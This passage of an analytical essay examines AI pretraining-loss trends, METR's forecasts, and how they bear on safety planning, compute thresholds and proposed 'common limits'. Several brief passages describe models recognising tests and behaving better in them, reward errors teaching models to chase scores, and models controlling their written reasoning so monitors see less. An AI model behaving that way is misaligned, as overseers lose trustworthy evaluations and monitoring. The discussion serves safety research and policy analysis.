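which from GPT-4's release in March 2023 means the beginning of 2030. OpenAI took 3.7 years. The size of the break is uncertain, however. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' losses, gives METR's range as a speed-up of 4 to 10 times.

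A scaling law in computing power would not by itself lead anyone to expect this. If computing power grows as e^(rt), the loss above the floor c shrinks as e^(−brt), and the yearly fall is

b·r·(loss − c).

If computing power grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more slowly as it approaches its floor. For the loss to fall seven times as fast from a lower starting point, r, the growth rate of the logarithm of computing power, would have to rise more than sevenfold. Computing power that had been growing fivefold a year would have to grow by a factor of more than 5^7, or about 80,000, each year.

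That calculation assumes that OpenAI had been scaling up steadily before 2026, but the individual losses suggest it had not. The table compares these losses with METR's old slope, starting from GPT-4, and with a scaling law for fivefold yearly growth. The law uses the exponent from the 2024 re-fit of the Chinchilla data, 0.178, and an assumed floor of 0.6. Both values are guesses when applied to code, so the last column is only an illustration.

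| Model | Years after GPT-4 | Measured loss | Old slope | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 0.904 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.0 | 0.876 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| o3 | 2.1 | 0.902 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.7 | 0.761 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The measured loss barely changed for two years, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. On these assumptions, the plateau is more surprising than the fall that followed it, and even Astra has a higher loss than uninterrupted growth would have produced. With the same exponent and growth rate, this remains true for any floor below about 0.68. The old slope of 0.022 is therefore an average of a large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and a long period of almost none, rather than a steady trend.

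gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation along these lines. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its problems, the company could apply all that research together and use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Gw does not claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

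The arithmetic is at least compatible with it. With the same exponent and floor, going from o3's loss to Astra's takes about 34 times as much effective compute. If compute grew fivefold a year for two years, it would supply a factor of 25, and better algorithms would need to supply only a further factor of about 1.4. With a floor of 0.5, the whole fall would take 11 times as much effective compute. If gw is right, the steep slope should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. OpenAI thinks another burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, so losses over the next year or two should help decide between these views.

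### Could the break be an artefact?

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how it was measured. One of his criticisms is that the test set consists of code, and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code. Their loss on code could therefore fall quickly without a similar improvement on other text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his results hardly depended on which one he used. But the models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict everything better, so the correlation could be strong even if a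 shift towards code exaggerated one company's progress in a single year.

Another possible source of error is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, each would be harder to predict, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on the old scale. Part of the apparent plateau would then be due to the change in tokens. But this can't explain the fall from o3 to Astra unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

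OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. If the penalty per token has a standard deviation of 2, an average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.02, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and o3. The later fall of 0.14 is seven times the standard error. All the models are also tested on the same tokens, so some of the noise cancels when comparing them. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the break. A bigger worry is that a small sample of one company's code may not represent text, or even code, in general.

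Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, and the size of the later drop supports his view. The ratio of seven is much less certain because it depends on the slope of the earlier period, when the changes were small enough for tokens and noise to matter.

### Capability scores broke at a different time

Pretraining loss does not fully measure ability. If it did, OpenAI's models should have stagnated until early 2026 and then surged, but their capability scores followed a different course. The table uses Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports it. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that losses are comparable only within one company, because each company measures them on its own data.

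| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Lorica's example of GPT-4o and o3 is one of several mismatches between loss and score. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so loss ranked the two in the wrong order. Claude's Sonnet models also gained more than ten points with no change in loss to three decimal places.

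From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's scores rose about 24 points a year while the loss did not change, so the 2024 acceleration appears in the scores but not in the loss. From o3 to Astra, the scores rose about 17 points a year while the loss fell steeply, so the large 2026 acceleration in the loss is hard to see in OpenAI's scores. These are only two intervals, and the first includes the one-off jump from reasoning, but they agree with METR's finding that ECI did not speed up in 2026 as much as the loss did.

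According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has proposed that the trends in OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures differ because models vary in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer. A developer could raise this gain, and so raise scores, without a better base model, or improve the base model without an equal gain from long answers, so the two trends could bend at different times. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

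Ivanov roughly estimated how much progress comes from something other than a lower loss by predicting each open model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) therefore came from other sources, such as reinforcement learning or more computation per answer. He doubts how well this estimate applies to the leading closed models. The share could also change, since his data cover only 18 months.

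### Anthropic's curve and the role of algorithms

Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss in his post. Kaplan replied in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's losses, which fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, an average of 0.018 a year. According to 机器之心, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 0.250 by April 2026 and an internal model 0.225 by November.

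Anthropic's curve also steepens, but less than OpenAI's. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which 机器之心 dates to September, the loss of released models fell by 0.031 a year, 1.8 times the early rate. Across the three unreleased models, from August to November, loss fell by 0.052 a year, 2.9 times the early rate. Combining released and unreleased models would exaggerate the speed-up, because an internal model appears on the chart months before it could have been released.

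The points may not be independent either. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov argues that both companies probably keep training existing base models between releases. If so, several points on a curve could be stages of one training run, and a slope through them would partly measure progress within that run.

Kaplan, whose name and Sam McCandlish's come first on the 2020 scaling-laws paper, now writes that improvements in algorithms have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could conceivably stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run. He adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research, because developers need it for experiments,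 synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said AI is beginning to do some of this algorithmic research, so progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer scales up one fixed method, so neither claim contradicts it. But if the method improves faster than the budget grows, the forecast depends mostly on how quickly people and AI find better methods, and nobody has a comparable law for that.

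Algorithmic progress is hard to measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates a method like the Beam team's conversion of loss into computing power with made-up numbers. In his example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the 2026 algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient.

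But many improvements help large runs more than small ones. If the company instead tries the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, it may find that the old algorithms would have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, a gain of 2.5. The tenfold gain in effective compute is then the product of a factor of 3 from computing power, 2.5 from algorithms and 1.33 that appears only when the two are combined. There is no rule for assigning this last factor to one or the other. A forecaster who credits it to algorithms will expect too much progress if budgets stop growing.

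Davidson thinks the distortion is small when companies compare models only a few months apart. It could be serious over several years, when training runs may grow a thousandfold. In another of his hypothetical examples, a new network design saves about 10% in small runs but is four times as efficient in runs 100,000 times larger.

### Which slope to extend

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Astra's loss was 0.761 in November 2026. If the loss keeps falling from there at METR's slope since February, it would reach that range in spring 2027. At the slope before February, it would do so between late 2029 and mid-2030. The two forecasts are about three years apart, though both slopes come from the same 13 models.

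The recent slope is probably the better guide for the next few months, especially since OpenAI already has an internal model at 0.732. It is less reliable further ahead, because the new trend had lasted only about nine months when METR measured it. As with Farmer and Lafond's cost trends, error in the slope is the main source of forecast error once a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back. A straight line through nine months of data also can't distinguish a catch-up, which would end sooner, from a lasting change in the pace of research.

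The loss is also a poor guide to what a model at 0.69 could do. OpenAI observed that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but it learned this only after they had reached that loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

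## Planning safety measures around curve forecasts

A safety planner has to judge whether a safeguard will be ready before AI systems reach the ability that makes it necessary. A developer can halt a training run in hours and repeat an existing evaluation in days or weeks, but building a new monitoring system or passing a law may take years. A forecast that is off by six months is accurate enough for some of these decisions but useless for others.

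### Two growth rates and a two-year safeguard

If the best models have a time horizon of h, the milestone is a horizon of H, and the horizon doubles every T months, then

warning time = T·log₂(H/h).

Suppose models can do one-hour tasks, and a planner wants a safeguard in place before they can do 40-hour tasks, a working week for a person. Task length would have to double 5.3 times, which would take 37 months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, or 19 months at the recent rate of one every three and a half months. A safeguard that takes two years to prepare would be ready 13 months early in the first case and five months late in the second. If both rates are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the safeguard will be late, even though the average of the two forecasts is 28 months.

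The table shows how much time is left if work begins at other horizons.

| Horizon when work begins | Months to 40 hours, doubling every 7 months | Months to 40 hours, doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 48 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 37 | 19 |
| 4 hours | 23 | 12 |
| 12 hours | 12 | 6 |

A planner who trusts the slower trend can wait until models reach a time horizon of 3.7 hours before starting work on safety measures, but one who trusts the faster trend has to start at 21 minutes. When METR first published its trend in 2025, the best model was already past that earlier point, at about 50 minutes, and the evidence for faster growth was still weak.

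Gaps between tests also reduce the warning time. If a developer tests its models every six months, the horizon can grow 3.3-fold between tests at the faster rate, so a trigger set at four hours might not fire until the horizon reaches 13 hours. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so on that evidence a 40-hour milestone could have been 20 months away at the slower rate, or already past.

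A horizon at 50% success may also be the wrong milestone. Under the simplest version of METR's curve, a model with a 10-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task 20% of the time. An attacker who can make five independent attempts at that task then has a 67% chance of at least one success, even though the model's horizon must still double twice to reach 40 hours.

### Thresholds in laws and company policies

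The simplest legal trigger is the amount of computation used in training. 机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The California law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use before training starts, so this trigger can give earlier notice than any test of the finished model.

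The line's weakness is that it stays fixed while algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs only 10²⁵ about two years later. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the line to be lowered to 10²⁵, which at that rate would offset only about two years of progress. Most of the models Anthropic has released this year fall below the current line. The California law still covers the company, because it applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the line. But the reports the law requires for each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller models.

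Company policies have used effective compute, which includes gains in efficiency, to schedule safety tests. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also set a target buffer of about sixfold in effective compute between the warning signs and the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies.

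If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about six months and a sixfold one about eight. Tests tied to effective compute come more often when progress speeds up, unlike tests on a fixed calendar. The eight-month buffer protects the developer from passing the dangerous level between two tests, but it is too short to prepare a safeguard that takes two years.

The buffer also works only if the warning signs appear at one-sixth or less of the effective compute at which the ability appears. GPT-3's arithmetic results can't confirm this, because its largest version, the first to add four-digit numbers, used 13 times as much compute as the next largest. A developer that infers effective compute from pretraining loss would have measured almost no gain between GPT-4o and o3, although the three-month rule would have caught that change.

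Other triggers depend directly on what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. One way to test for this ability is to have novices work through a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

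People who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on a rule of this kind, because it takes effect only if the ability appears. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, made this point in a call for research proposals. It added that such rules depend on accurate evaluations, and judged that evaluations were "not on track" to fill that role.

A single test score makes a poor trigger for safety measures because models eventually approach the highest score the test allows. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, two years later, scored 90.2%. A rule with a 95% threshold would never have taken effect, however capable the models became. A combined index such as the ECI stays useful for longer because developers can add harder tests to it. According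 to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its scaling policy.

New abilities can also create problems that no existing test covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. After these failures, OpenAI paused internal access, then built new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

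### Pachocki's common limits

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of his November post, which proposed a way to slow down.

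Pachocki doesn't know which transformative abilities will appear once OpenAI's models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current alignment audits to work less well on these models, which will more often recognise when someone is testing them. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate the models by the time anyone first uses them.

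He then proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Developers can set a limit of this kind without predicting when models will reach it, but the delay it causes depends on that date. OpenAI's unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November. At the slope since February, 0.70 is two and a half months away and 0.68 is four months away. At the earlier slope, they are 17 and 28 months away. If the new monitors took a year to develop, developers would have to wait at the limit for eight to ten months at the recent slope and not at all at the earlier one.

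According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki chose loss because it expresses a broad range of abilities in one number and saturates less easily than benchmarks. His other reasons are that it can give warning of abilities nobody is testing for and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

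However, developers can learn little from a falling loss about which abilities are coming. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an educated guess about where new dangers begin. Developers could stop there and find that the dangerous ability had already appeared at 0.72, or that nothing important changes until 0.65.

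### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan first objects that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore a good reason to test a model, but a model shouldn't be exempt from testing because its loss is high.

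His second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting a target on it. According to 机器之心, he lists several ways to make loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by doing this. The developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it to lower its score on a capability index, and Kaplan thinks auditors would catch the lie more easily.

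The third objection is that limiting pretraining could make models less safe, because developers would turn to smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a reward error in even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan supports the objection with automated audits of four models that went through later training at about the same time. The models with stronger base models behaved better. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

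This evidence is weak. It covers only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, which may have made it behave better in them. The comparison also omits the case he worries about, a small base model with unusually heavy reinforcement learning.

However, OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan concedes both findings but expects monitors built on stronger models to improve too. Neither company has shown which stage of training creates more risk.

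Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, and how much people remain involved

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing the share of research done by AI, the quality of oversight of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait for a period after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research.

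These measures would have flagged o3, but they have drawbacks. A developer can measure the capability score only once the model exists, so it gives less notice than loss. Even a shared index needs common rules for testing. For example, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Finally, Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

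Both companies have agreed to host outside evaluators, who would have access to internal models and check the figures. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the strongest evidence. So an evaluator could probably tell the public that a developer had crossed a limit, but outsiders could not use redacted data to backtest a forecast.

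### Responses from outside the two companies

Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' loss per token and would make them seem closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. One way is to divide the total loss on a passage by the number of characters instead of tokens.

Gaming a perplexity limit is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones. It also isn't always clear what counts as cheating, because a developer might have good reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token.

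Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that, during the limit, researchers would keep finding better algorithms that their company could not yet use in full. If efficiency triples each year, the first training run after a two-year limit could use a ninefold gain at once. A competitor could also steal the algorithms in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a delay has value even if some of the lost progress is made up later. They would prefer it with restrictions on research into pretraining algorithms.

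In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he thinks limits on model capability are the wrong approach because research continues while they are in place. He prefers caps on computing power or a delay before developers use new models. Davidmanheim answers that loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

Ivanov estimates that 52% of open models' progress came from sources other than a lower loss, and infers that such a limit could at most halve the pace. As a rough guide, if growth in time horizons slowed by the same proportion, the 19 months in the example above would become 36, and the two-year safeguard would be ready in time. At the top of his range, 75%, the 19 months would become 25, which leaves almost no margin. Both figures assume that developers don't respond by putting more effort into reinforcement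 learning, but Kaplan expects that they will.

Lorica would watch what share of the work of developing new models AI does, and whether monitoring improves. Both affect the length of the warning. If AI speeds up research, T in the formula shrinks while the safeguard is being built.

### Forecasting practices tested on past cases

Forecasters should publish backtests, because a bad formula can still fit past data closely. In Nagy and colleagues' study of production costs, a formula that combined time with output fitted the past well, and only the backtest showed how badly it predicted. The backtest should include the forecast that nothing will change, which beat every formula over short ranges in the Learning Curve Database. Even a forecast that passes a backtest can fail when the technology changes. The lines in Moore's speech forecast could have passed a backtest on the older recognisers,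 but neural networks would still have made them irrelevant.

The published range should widen the further ahead the forecast extends. If the error model for production costs also applies to OpenAI's loss, the uncertain slope contributes four times as much variance as future shocks do to a forecast three years ahead from nine months of data. Cotra and Denain's recent slope is therefore a weak basis for a plan that extends to 2029. Even a wide range covers only the errors the forecaster thought of, as Cotra found within weeks of publishing her forecast of time horizons for 2026.

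Fitting curves with and without a floor shows how much a forecast depends on that choice. Someone who fitted a floor in 2025 to OpenAI's losses, which had nearly plateaued after GPT-4, might have concluded that a loss of 0.76 was out of reach. A straight line at the older average slope put it at the beginning of 2030. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November 2026, and Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not reached a plateau. It is better to plan safety measures around the earlier forecast date, although in this case even that was three years too late. A floor deserves more weight when there is independent evidence for it, such as the minimum cycle time of Crossman's cigar machines.

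Planners also need to watch for new methods and measure them at several scales. In Koehn and Knowles's comparison, a planner who saw only the test at the smallest scale would have dismissed neural translation, but a second, larger test would have shown how steeply it was improving. The release of the first reasoning model in September 2024 was a similar signal, and a cautious planner could have halved the assumed doubling time then instead of waiting for METR's revised figures.

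Triggers should depend on measured ability as well as on inputs, because each catches things the other misses. Tests of ability would have flagged o3 and the Claude models below 10²⁶ operations. But on the exam questions that Du and colleagues studied, neither accuracy nor the probability of the right answer moved until the loss had fallen to a certain level, so a planner who watched only those scores would have had no warning. Planners could use computing power, loss and elapsed time to decide when to test a model, and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs.

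### Acting too early and too late

OpenAI's experience in July was a mild case of acting too late, because few people were using the model and the company could withdraw it while building new safeguards. A developer that had already published the model's weights could not have withdrawn it.

Acting too early also has drawbacks. An evaluation written years ahead may be saturated, or test for the wrong thing, by the time anyone needs it. Slower training also delays useful systems, including defensive ones. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, although he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI development and resume later in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to adjusting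 its speed to what institutions can handle, but says nobody has yet worked out how.

The balance of these costs differs between preparing and stopping. Let c be the extra cost of starting on a safeguard now, L the damage if it is late, and p the chance that waiting would make it late. Starting now is worthwhile if

c < p·L.

Suppose the damage a safeguard would prevent (L) is 20 times the cost of starting work on it (c). Starting is then worthwhile whenever the probability of the faster trend (p) is above 5%, so a planner who puts that probability at 10% should start. If halting development would prevent the same damage but cost five times as much as starting on the safeguard, halting is worthwhile only when p is above 25%. The same forecast can therefore justify preparation without justifying a halt. These ratios are invented, and for an ability that nobody has seen yet, L is even harder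 to estimate than p.

Planners can also reduce the cost of starting early by doing the slow but cheap parts first. If the two-year safeguard takes six months to design and 18 months to build, a team could finish the design before models reach one-hour tasks. Construction could then start when models reach one-hour tasks and end just before they reach 40-hour tasks, even if the horizon doubled every three and a half months.
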